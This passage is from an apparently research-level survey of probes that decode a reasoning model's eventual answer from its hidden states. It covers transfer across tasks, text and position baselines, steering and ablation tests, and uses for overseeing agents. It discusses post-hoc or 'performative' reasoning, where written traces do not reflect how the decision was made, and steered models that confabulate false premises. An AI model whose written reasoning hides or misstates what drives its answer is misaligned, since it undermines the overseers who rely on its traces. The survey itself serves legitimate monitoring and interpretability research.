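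Similarity between tasks may not always predict transfer. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, the probe trained on MATH scores 0.55 on GSM8K, which is also mathematics, and 0.76 on KnowLogic. The probe trained on GSM8K for the same model also did badly on GSM8K, classifying almost every answer as correct, so wrong answers on that dataset may be hard to detect in this model. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the MATH probe scores 0.89 on GSM8K and 0.72 on KnowLogic, which is closer to what one would expect from the similarity of the tasks.

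### Six hundred pairs of tasks

Four datasets are too few to show how transfer changes with distance from the training task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) covers 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic, object tracking, geometry, common sense and language. It uses two smaller models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, neither trained to reason at length.

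Their probe predicts a different target from the four discussed so far. They run the model on a question twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to answer immediately. They then replace the last hidden state of the immediate-answer prompt with a hidden state from the reasoning, at the same layer. If the model then answers correctly, they label the hidden state from the reasoning "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They train a single-token linear probe to predict this label. The label reflects whether a hidden state can help the model answer correctly more than whether the model has settled on an answer.

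They trained a probe on each task and tested it on the 24 others, which gives 600 pairs per model. For each of the two models, 587 pairs came out above chance. This sounds stronger than it is, since an AUROC of 0.51 counts as above chance. The averages are more informative:

| What is new | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The task, with the same type of reasoning | 0.71 | 0.67 |
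| The task and the type of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 |

A probe keeps about 60% of its margin above 0.5 when tested on a similar task, and a little under half when tested on a task that uses a different type of reasoning. To check whether the reasoning types matter, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled them among the tasks 100,000 times. No shuffle produced as large a gap between similar and dissimilar pairs of tasks as the real grouping did.

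Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested whether the probes transfer by detecting how far the reasoning has got. A probe could score well on any task this way, because hidden states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. They trained control probes that could use only this pattern. These averaged 0.52 and 0.51 on other tasks, so position accounts for little of the transfer.

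Arithmetic transfers worst in LLaMA 3.1 8B. Probes trained on arithmetic score 0.55–0.60 on other types of reasoning, and probes trained on other types score 0.55–0.63 on arithmetic. Among the remaining types, scores range from 0.62 to 0.75. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that arithmetic requires multi-step computation that the other tasks don't share. But the three arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numerical answers, while the answers to the others are a letter, true or false, or yes or no. The drop could therefore come from the answer format, which also changes when Scalena and colleagues move their probes from MATH-500 to GPQA-Diamond. Repeating the test with four-option arithmetic questions would separate the two explanations.

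Some of the loss may come from how probes learn. A probe's weights must both separate the two classes and cancel out unrelated variation in the hidden states. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained five versions of each probe on overlapping sets of questions. The weights of the two least similar versions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. The difference between the average recovering state and the average failed state was more stable, with a similarity of 0.99. Weights that depend on the particular training questions are likely to work less well on a new task. A classifier based on the difference between the averages might transfer better, but Mehrafarin and Konstas did not test this.

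These results can't be applied directly to attention probes on reasoning models. Mehrafarin and Konstas note that models trained to reason at length may represent the two classes differently, and their own probes read only one token. Still, the pattern is a reason not to generalise from one or two favourable pairs of tests. If the same decline held for answer-formation probes, good results on AIME 2025 would be weak evidence of good performance on unrelated tasks.

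### Code, free-form answers and agents

All these tests use questions with one short answer. Scalena and colleagues leave code, open-ended questions and multilingual reasoning to future work, and they did not test agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools. There is no known test of an answer-formation probe on such work, though a recent one could exist. This is a serious gap for oversight because developers read traces partly to catch unauthorized actions by agents.

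The first difficulty is producing the labels. Forced answering needs a short suffix that leads straight to an answer and a way to check whether two answers match. Two programs can look different but do the same thing, so the researcher would have to run both on test cases after every sentence of the trace. For an essay, it isn't clear what would count as a match.

Agents add a further complication because they receive new information as they work. An agent looking for a bug may settle on one file, and a failed test can then give it good reason to reconsider. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may have no commitment boundary, or a different sort of boundary. An agent may also settle many small questions one after another, and training traces with a single final answer contain no examples of what happens after the first is settled.

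An easier first test would use decisions with a few known options, such as which of four files the agent will edit next. Researchers could stop the agent before it acts, force it to choose, and compare that choice with what it does when uninterrupted. They could apply an option-letter probe if the files were labeled with letters, and a stage probe even if they weren't. Running both probes before and after a tool returns its result would also show whether a probe trained on exam questions can detect when an agent changes its decision.

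## Checking what the probe's score comes from

A probe that predicts the final answer on held-out questions has found a pattern in the hidden states, but the pattern need not be an answer the model has already formed. The answer may already appear in the text of the trace, or the model may be about to write it. The probe may also be predicting the answer from the position in the trace or computing it from the question. Each explanation leads to different predictions, so researchers can test for it.

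### The answer may be in the text

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) note in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that hidden states are a deterministic function of the tokens so far, so a powerful enough reader of the text could match any probe. But if even a simple reader could match a probe, the probe's success would reveal little that the trace doesn't already show.

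Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with a text monitor. The monitor lags behind the probe on easy questions, but the probe was trained on thousands of labelled traces and the monitor wasn't trained on any of them. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the text of the same prefixes with the same labels.

Studies of other probes have made this comparison, usually with TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs and gives rare words more weight. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), probes predicted which files were locked while Qwen3-8B worked as an agent. They were 79% accurate on average and the TF-IDF classifier was 77% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. A program that replayed the visible history recovered every lock state exactly, so the text contained all the necessary information and the probes extracted it poorly.

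Probes did better in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which classified the kind of operation a piece of reasoning performs. Overall, they beat the best word-count classifier in all three models tested. The main exception was decomposition, which is easy to recognise from stock phrases in the text.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studies whether a model decides to intervene or abstain. Its probes beat a TF-IDF text classifier only modestly before the reasoning but substantially after it. The paper concludes that new information about the decision appears in the hidden states during reasoning. However, it describes the text classifier as trained on the input text, to measure what the prompt already contains. If that classifier never saw the reasoning, the larger gap afterward could just mean that the reasoning states the decision.

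Deleting sentences that state the answer as a precaution may not remove much information about it, because the remaining text can evidently still indicate the answer. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), a second model was given written reasoning and asked to answer. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, removing every explicit statement of the answer changed the second model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

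Beating TF-IDF isn't conclusive either, because word counts can't distinguish "B, not C" from "C, not B". A stronger baseline would be the same attention probe trained on the hidden states of a second, smaller model as it reads DeepSeek-R1's traces. If that probe did equally well, the signal would not be specific to DeepSeek-R1. The second model might know many of the answers itself, so the most informative questions would be those DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong.

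### The model may be about to write the answer

A probe could also predict the final answer well just before the model writes it, even if the model hasn't decided on an answer. Han and colleagues test this by training probes at the same position to predict either the final answer or the imminent mention (the candidate the model will name next).

The main task, DecisionDepth, uses synthetic puzzles where every candidate appears once, in the same role and in a random place, so that no surface feature identifies the answer. Suppose the candidates are five people and the model writes "Birch fails the second rule, so it must be Cedar". At the token before "Birch", the model is about to name Birch, but its final answer will be Cedar. The main analysis uses the first such position in each trace, before the model has named the right candidate, and includes only traces that end with the correct answer.

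The probe reads a single token. It gives each candidate k the score

sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ)

where x is the hidden state after normalisation and aₖ is a vector for the candidate, taken from the same layer of the same model. The learned matrices U and V reduce each vector to four numbers. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe has 20,480 parameters. Han and colleagues train one copy for each target.

The two targets need different chance levels, or nulls. With K candidates, a blind guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The imminent mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right one would score 1/(K − 1). For five candidates, the nulls are 20% and 25%. The emission gap is the difference between the two scores after subtracting each null:

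gap = [Acc(next mention) − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [Acc(final answer) − average of 1/K]

| Model | Next mention (null) | Final answer (null) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation is (0.867 − 0.244) − (0.240 − 0.192) = 0.623 − 0.048 = 0.575. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rounded figures give 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697. The score for the final answer does not reach the threshold of z = 3 in either model.

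The probe predicts the final answer more accurately as the model gets closer to writing it. In Qwen3.5-4B's conclusion, the probe's accuracy is 0.182 sixteen tokens before the first mention of the answer, no better than guessing. It rises to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then falls to 0.389 two tokens after. A study that measured only the last position before the answer would report that the answer is highly decodable.

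For Qwen3.5-4B, the large gap appears at every tested layer from 20 onwards, not just at the last layer, where the hidden state must predict the next token. The gap is also 0.511 on a public set of ordering puzzles, but some of the positions used there come after the model has named the answer. Only 61 puzzles had a suitable earlier position.

These results show that the imminent mention can be a very strong signal, but they don't show that other answer probes rely on it. On DecisionDepth, the probe is still at chance halfway through the text, and Llama-3.1-8B answers no better than chance without writing out its reasoning. The final answer may be hard to read because the model hasn't worked it out yet, as in the Parity task that Xu and colleagues studied.

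DeepSeek-R1's trace on the "New World Order" question is also hard to explain this way. If the probe were detecting which option the model would mention next, its prediction should have changed as the model discussed different options, but it stayed at B.

### Planted signals

A low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe is insensitive. To check this, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state at three strengths and retrained the probe.

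| Strength of the planted signal | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| 0.03 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.867 |

The probe can thus detect a signal of this form at a tenth of full strength. Han and colleagues infer that any natural signal is weaker than about one thirtieth in Qwen3.5-4B, and between one thirtieth and one tenth in Llama-3.1-8B. The lower bounds are less secure than the result at a tenth of full strength. Planting the weakest signal in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score from 0.240 to 0.217, which must be noise, because added information about the answer should not make it harder to read. The rise from 0.221 to 0.249 in Qwen3.5-4B is about the same size, so it could be noise too.

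Even that result covers only one way of representing the answer, and the probe might miss an answer that the model encodes along a different direction. The argument applies only to DecisionDepth, because on the ordering puzzles the probe didn't detect the planted signal at a tenth of full strength.

### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues also report evidence for the opposite conclusion. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions in thinking mode and trained attention probes that read every token so far except the first. In this experiment, they defined the imminent mention as the first option letter the model would refer to within the next 64 tokens. They tested every position where that letter differed from the final answer, across 467 questions.

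The final answer is much easier to read than the next mention, even though the model is about to name a different option. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter by 0.628, while the probe for the next mention beat it by 0.230. The gap is 0.398, with an interval from 0.336 to 0.459. At layer 31, the gap is 0.403.

Part of the difference comes from the labels. The next mention is harder to predict because it changes during a trace, while the final answer stays the same. Han and colleagues therefore divided each lead by the largest lead possible. The final answer still scored higher, at 0.868 compared with 0.324 for the next mention.

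Copying the text doesn't explain the result either. A rule that always outputs the last letter mentioned beats the baseline by only 0.175 when predicting the final answer. On questions with positions both before and after the answer's first mention, the probe is right 73% of the time before the mention and 90% after. A text classifier that learned subtler cues would be a harder test.

The two sets of results differ in almost every respect:

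| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Thinking mode | Off | On |
| Positions | One per trace, just before a wrong candidate | Every position where the next letter is not the final one |
| Tokens the probe reads | One | All so far |
| Baseline | 1/(K − 1) and 1/K | Most common letter |
| Traces | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |

Han and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model and task by running Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the same method. The attempt failed because the attention probes for the next mention did not train properly on DecisionDepth, so neither model has a valid result there. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B gave a difference of −0.356 at layer 19, similar to Qwen3-8B's. Han and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they changed the rules after an earlier training check had failed. If the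 result holds, the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-4B appears on both sides of the comparison.

The task is a plausible cause, since models can answer many MMLU questions from memory, but the probe may also matter. Han and colleagues used a single-token probe on Qwen3.5-4B at the end of MMLU prompts, and it read the final answer with an accuracy of only 0.266, compared with 0.250 for guessing. The same probe recovered a planted signal at a tenth of full strength with an accuracy of 0.882.

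To separate these causes without solving the training problem on DecisionDepth, researchers could train the single-token probe for both targets at the MMLU positions already used for the attention probe. If the next mention became easier to read than the final answer, the number of tokens each probe reads would explain much of the reversal.

### Position and trace length

A stage probe's score could come from position, because final-guess sentences tend to come late in a trace. The probe could detect how long the model has been reasoning and predict final-guess after a typical interval. Position is a much weaker explanation for an option-letter probe's score, because position alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is B or C.

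Subhnil and colleagues show how strong such a rule can be on the related problem of finding the step at which a wrong trace becomes unrecoverable. They studied traces from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics. To label the failing step, they generated several continuations from many points in each trace and picked the first step after which the success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the trace.

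Their baseline uses nothing but the number of steps, L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

The rule uses a single number, f, chosen on separate problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, it predicts that step 15 is the failing step. The rule works fairly well because the failing step typically comes 70–75% of the way through.

The main probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from every step of a finished trace and was trained directly on the failing steps. On 2,289 held-out traces from the smaller model, the probe came within two steps of the correct step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The paper reports that the probe beat the rule in none of 10 runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, two versions of a different probe scored 42.9% and 40.5%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

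The hidden states may still contain information beyond length. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one version of the training loss, but not clearly with the other. The labels are also noisy because they rest on only 4 to 16 continuations per point. In about half the traces, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step because of a mistake in locating tokens. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the test with corrected positions.

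Correctness probes also had only a small advantage over a text classifier. The researchers' probe predicted whether a trace's final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A text classifier that used only eleven features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checks its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead is probably real, but it is smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for attributing it to the hidden states. When they removed the influence of trace length, problem difficulty and three other variables from the probe's score, its AUROC fell to about 0.73 and 0.72.

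The stage probe of Scalena and colleagues beats fixed stopping points for early answers, which suggests that it uses more than average position. A length rule fitted separately to each model would be a stronger baseline for locating the commitment boundary. That rule requires the finished trace, so a fair baseline for live use would instead use the number of sentences written so far.

Another check is to score the probe separately in each part of the trace. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* does this for its probes on Qwen3-8B and reports AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.97 in every fifth of the trace. A probe that used only position in the trace could not score this high within such short sections.

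### The probe may work out the answer itself

To test whether their attention probe does its own computation, Boppana and colleagues train the same probe on random labels. At its best layer, the randomly trained probe predicts DeepSeek-R1's final answer 28.24% of the time, which is about chance. They conclude that the real probe is reading out information and not "performing separate extra computation".

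That conclusion doesn't follow, because the control can't distinguish a probe that solves the questions itself from one that reads out the model's answer. A probe large enough to solve MMLU questions from their wording alone would do well on new questions if it were trained on DeepSeek-R1's real answers. If it were trained on random letters, it could memorise the training set but would score at chance on the test set, because the letters assigned to some questions can't be used to predict the letters assigned to others. A probe that only read out the model's answer would produce the same two results.

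Training a probe on shuffled labels can expose a misleading baseline. In Han and colleagues' experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, such a probe predicted the next option with an accuracy of 0.426, well above the expected one third, because models tend to discuss the options in order. They therefore drew no conclusion from that experiment.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a different use of randomness, called a control task. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "run" might always be 3 and "house" always 7. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's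 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and a low value means the probe could have succeeded on the real task through memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that several popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective.

Control tasks depend on the same words appearing in training and testing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises them partly for this reason, noting that the best possible model for a control task memorises the labels of words it has seen and guesses the most frequent label for the rest. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, no test word occurs in training, so a probe that only memorised words would score at chance. Boppana and colleagues hold out whole questions, which gives similar protection against memorising but none against a probe that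 learns a general way to solve questions.

To check whether an attention probe does its own computation, it could be trained on a label that it could compute from the prompt but the model is unlikely to compute, such as which option contains the most words. If the probe learned to predict this label on new questions, it could probably combine information across tokens by itself. Failure would suggest that this ability is limited, provided training had worked.

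The early layers of DeepSeek-R1 provide a natural version of this test, and better evidence than the random-label control. Their hidden states stay close to the words of the question and the trace, but the same kind of probe fails there and succeeds from about layer 20. If the probe could solve the questions from their wording, or find the answer by picking out individual words, it should have had some success on the early layers.

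The early probes' failure doesn't rule out a probe that reads the meaning of the text. A sentence suggesting that B is correct may be easy to interpret at layer 32, after the model has combined the sentence's words, but unreadable at layer 5. It would also help to know how the early probes perform on the closing lines of a trace. If they can't read the letter even where the model has written it down, their failure elsewhere is weak evidence.

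The same argument doesn't work for GPT-OSS 120B, because its first few layers allow some decoding. A text-only classifier would show how much of the GPT-OSS probe's score comes from the wording.

Boppana and colleagues also report that successful probes beat chance before the reasoning starts, while the model is still processing the question. Their prompt puts the question before the four options. Until the options appear, nothing determines which letter is right, so a probe that beat chance there would have to be using some other pattern, such as a link between certain subjects and certain letters. Separately scoring the tokens that come before the options would check for this and take very little work.

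Han and colleagues also report evidence against a probe solving the task itself. On DecisionDepth, they trained probes of increasing size to predict the answer from hidden states over the puzzle, before any reasoning. As the probes grew to 6.3 million parameters, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around chance. The larger probes memorised their training data without learning to solve the puzzles.

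On the 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the probe for the final answer gave the model's wrong letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time. A probe that solved the questions itself should have given the correct letter more often. Boppana and colleagues could run the same check on DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers.

### Baselines for a convincing study

For an answer probe on reasoning traces, the most useful set of comparisons would be:

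- **Text:** a classifier trained on the same prefixes and labels, preferably a small language model and not just word counts.
- **Imminent mention:** a second probe for the next candidate at the same positions, with its own null, and a separate score for positions where the next candidate isn't the final answer.
- **Position:** a rule fitted to trace length or to the number of sentences so far, and the probe's score within narrow bands of the trace.
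- **Uncertainty:** a classifier that uses only how spread out the model's output probabilities are.
- **Computation:** the same probe trained on an irrelevant property of the prompt, and its predictions on questions the model gets wrong.
- **Sensitivity:** planted signals at several strengths wherever the probe finds nothing.

The uncertainty baseline is easy to overlook. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's answers to physics questions were sensitive to a shortcut. A classifier using only the entropy of the model's output reached 0.727 AUROC, just 0.033 below the probe, and with 135 groups of questions that difference could easily be chance. Comparing the probe only with TF-IDF, which it beat by 0.11, would have made the evidence for the hidden states look stronger. Stage probes may also be picking up uncertainty, because Scalena and colleagues define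 the stage labels partly by the model's confidence.

Researchers should tune each baseline as much as the probe and compare them on the same held-out questions. They should also choose the layer without using the test set, as *Why2Speak* does by selecting it within the training data. Boppana and colleagues have already saved DeepSeek-R1's hidden states at every layer and token, so they could run most of these comparisons without generating new traces.

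## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the answer can be decoded, because the probe may be reading a copy that later layers don't use. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Steering and ablation

The two main tests both need a direction in the space of hidden states. A linear probe supplies one through its weights, since moving a hidden state along the row for B minus the row for C makes the probe favour B over C. Steering adds a multiple of such a direction w:

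h̃ = h + αw

Ablation removes whatever the hidden state contains along a direction d of length 1:

h̃ = h − (h · d)d

Suppose h = (3, 2) and the second number represents support for option B. Ablating along d = (0, 1) gives (3, 0), which removes the support for B. Steering with w = (0, −1) and α = 4 gives (3, −2), which counts against B. In both cases, the model then continues computing from the edited state.

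If steering along a direction changes the answer as intended, later layers must respond to that direction. The model may still not rely on it normally, because a large edit can create a hidden state that the model would never produce on its own. Ablation comes closer to testing normal use because it tests whether the model needs the information. But either edit could change the answer just by damaging the model, so researchers compare it with an equally large edit in an unrelated direction.

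A null result supports a weaker conclusion than a positive one. The model may not use the direction, but it may also have copies of the information at other tokens or layers. The edit may be too weak, or the direction may predict the answer well even though the model uses a different one. A null result is stronger evidence if the same method has worked in a case where it should.

### Steering toward the opposite answer

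In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none trained to reason at length. The four tasks have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They randomised which option letter meant yes, so the probe had to predict yes or no rather than the letter.

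The probe reads the hidden state at the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. Its direction w is the average hidden state for questions the model goes on to answer yes, minus the average for those it answers no. The table gives the range across the five models and how often the answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with "..." or a misleading argument.

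| Task | Probe AUC | Changed with reasoning removed | Changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe does worst on logical deduction, which is also where reasoning generally helps most. Reasoning raises Gemma 2 9B's accuracy there from 65% to 90%, which suggests that the model works out many of these answers while writing.

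For the steering test, Cox and colleagues chose the layer where the probe did best and added αw to the hidden state of every token after the prompt. They used questions the model had answered correctly and steered it toward the opposite answer, raising the strength α from 2 to 20. As a control, they steered other runs with random vectors orthogonal to w and of the same length.

Steering along w flipped more answers than steering along random directions in every model and task. As steering strength increased, the flip rate for random directions generally leveled off around 50%, as one would expect if the model were reduced to guessing between two options. A high flip rate is therefore evidence that w specifically controls the answer only where it clearly exceeds the random rate at the same strength. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random steering affected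 these larger models less.

The control is conservative because it includes questions that the model had answered wrongly, and those answers are probably easier to flip. But it is also lenient, because most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions probably correspond to little that the model represents. A stricter control would use a direction that the model clearly represents but that has no bearing on the answer, such as the difference between questions about football and questions about tennis.

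Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that they steered the tokens where the model writes its answer. Some of the effect could therefore come from pushing the model toward "yes" or "no" at the last moment, without changing anything it had settled earlier. They suggest switching the steering off before the answer phrase. Editing only the colon would be a stricter test, since the probe read the information there.

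The result did not hold for the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS 20B. Its probe exceeded an AUC of 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task steering had a negligible effect compared with the random control. The researchers speculate that reasoning models depend more on what they have written. Their steering method may also be too weak for such a model, so this null result doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction.

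### What the steered models wrote

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed. Some models made up a fact to support the new answer, which the researchers call confabulation. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others drew a conclusion that did not follow from true premises. Gemma 2 2B restated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

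The researchers argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, because the model has to produce a falsehood that fits the new answer. They also argue that when the written reasoning doesn't support the conclusion, the direction must have affected the answer without going through that reasoning. But steering the answer tokens directly would also produce unsupported conclusions.

Steering may also flip answers by damaging the model in general. To check the judge's consistency, the researchers drew a random sample of 200 classified responses. It contained 47 confabulations, 40 cases of true premises with an unsupported conclusion, and 108 cases in which the model both stated something false and drew a conclusion that did not follow. This last category grew with steering strength, as one would expect if the edit were breaking the model. The flips at low strength are therefore better evidence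 that the model uses what the probe reads. At a strength of 2, for example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed its verdict on "telling on people" from inappropriate to appropriate by describing it as whistleblowing.

### Removing the answer token's direction

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ablation in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They read hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to earlier layers and needs no training. At each step of a trace, they checked whether the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had already stated that answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

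To test whether the model uses this signal, they took the direction that the output layer associates with the answer token and projected it out of the hidden state at the final token position. The model then generated a new response. The table shows how often its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right for selected combinations. The percentages in the header are layer depths, and R1 marks Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

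| Model and test | 50% | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| R1 7B, ProsQA | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| R1 32B, ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| R1 32B, GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The peaks of 23%, 38% and 55% that Li and colleagues emphasise are among the highest of 48 results. The averages for the four models they tested are between 12% and 17%. The 7-billion-parameter models answered 60 questions per test and the 32-billion-parameter ones only 20, so the 55% peak is 11 of 20 questions.

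Li and colleagues multiplied the part to be subtracted by 1, 3, 5 or 10 and reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. Only a strength of 1 is a true ablation, which just removes the direction. Larger strengths reverse it and steer the model strongly away from the answer. In the example with h = (3, 2), a strength of 3 turns the 2 into −4, and a strength of 10 turns it into −18. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reporting the strongest effect may overstate the result at any single setting.

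The highest figure comes with clear signs that the edits damaged the model's output. The paper prints three outputs from the 32-billion-parameter model on ProsQA, a planning test with invented words, at the layer where 55% of answers changed. Two of them, at strengths of 5 and 10, break down into repeated fragments of the answer word. In the third, the sentences stay intact but the model writes "wumpu" for "wumpus". Without any edit, this model gets 98% of ProsQA questions right, so almost any damage would count as a changed answer.

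The misspelled answer also points to a problem with the choice of direction. The model uses that direction to write the token, so removing it makes the token hard to write whether or not the model had already settled on that answer. The low rates on GPQA-Diamond show that the edit doesn't break the model everywhere, but each edit there targets a different token. A better comparison would remove the direction of a wrong option at the same strength and count only fluent responses that end in a different answer.

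### Changing a carry in addition

Multi-digit addition allows a stricter test, because on well-chosen problems flipping a carry should change only one known digit. Dalton's attempts to control carries failed. Dalton compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, and the second also had preference training and reinforcement learning.

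Linear probes read the incoming carry about equally well in both versions. At the end of the prompt, their accuracy was 71.1% in the first version and 73.8% in the second, compared with 57.3% for always choosing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the reasoning, their accuracy was 57.2% and 60.8%, little or no better than that baseline.

Dalton steered by replacing the hidden state's component along the probe direction with the average for the opposite carry, which keeps the edit within a natural range. Compared with random directions, this changed the odds of the predicted answer by less than half a percent in either version. Each edit changed only one token at one layer. One of the three positions tested was two thirds of the way through the reasoning, where there was hardly any readable carry to steer.

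Two broader edits did little better. One swapped a learned part of the hidden state, about half its dimensions, between problems with opposite carries. This produced exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 pairs for the first version and 12.5% for the second. The other replaced the whole hidden states of eight tokens at layer 27 and never produced the predicted answer. A badly chosen probe direction can't explain that failure, but the digits to be added were still in the prompt, so the model could have recomputed the carry.

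### Decodability and commitment

Dalton also examined when directly elicited answers become stable. In one test of 100 problems, the two versions answered 99% and 98% correctly with no reasoning. When Dalton cut them off two thirds of the way through their own reasoning, they answered 19% and 17% correctly. With the complete reasoning, they answered 89% and 95% correctly.

A second test used 231 traces from three versions of the model, including one after preference training. An answer counted as committed from the earliest point after which all forced answers were correct. Across the pairings of the version that wrote the trace with the version that continued it, at most 18.8% of cases were committed halfway through the trace and at most 44.4% at 80% of it. By the end, between 40.0% and 84.4% were committed.

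From this, Dalton argues that a probe can read the eventual answer early without the model having committed to it. The model might not favour that answer at that point, later reasoning might overturn it, and the information the probe reads might not cause the output. Dalton applies this argument to Boppana and colleagues' early readings, and recommends that work on early stopping, including Scalena and colleagues', check probe readings against the model's own answers, whether those answers persist, and the results of causal interventions.

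The distinction is sound, but the addition results demonstrate it only weakly, because the probes could read the carry, whereas it was the whole answer that was unstable. Probes for the answer's digits scored 22.8% and 22.7% at the end of the prompt, below the 25.2% that always choosing the most common digit would score. Dalton therefore never had an answer that was readable early and later proved unstable. If anything, the model could give the answer when these probes could not read it.

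Interrupting a model partway through arithmetic also makes its answers look less stable than they are, since a forced answer may be only a partial result, as Dalton recognises. The definition of commitment requires correct answers, so a model that settles early on a wrong one never counts as committed.

Boppana and colleagues' results already address part of the objection for easy questions, where forced answering shows that DeepSeek-R1 often favours its final letter from the start. Scalena and colleagues don't require every forced answer after their boundary to agree. They could apply Dalton's rule to the answers they have already collected, using the model's own final answer in place of the correct one. If the rule gave a point close to their boundary, that would support their claim that the answer is stable after the boundary, though it wouldn't show that the model uses what their probe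 reads.

### Interventions that failed their own checks

Han and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B on their synthetic puzzles by moving hidden states at layer 20 in the direction that most increased their probe's preference for another candidate. As a first check, they steered toward a different candidate just as the model was about to write its answer, where the method should obviously work. The answer changed in none of 400 cases. They therefore drew no conclusion, and the result is not evidence for or against the steering effects that Cox and colleagues report.

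In an exploratory follow-up, Han and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any edit. Han and colleagues point out that the first result is nearly what one should expect, since the swapped-in state already encodes the next name. They didn't decide in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no change, so this experiment doesn't establish that the answer is independent of the swapped state either.

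### Changing the text instead

Cutting or corrupting a trace tests whether the model uses the words it has written. It also shows how easily an early answer can be changed, but not whether the model uses the direction a probe reads. On the anachronism task, the probe of Cox and colleagues reads the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning starts, and removing the reasoning rarely changes that answer. Yet a misleading argument changes it more than half the time in every model.

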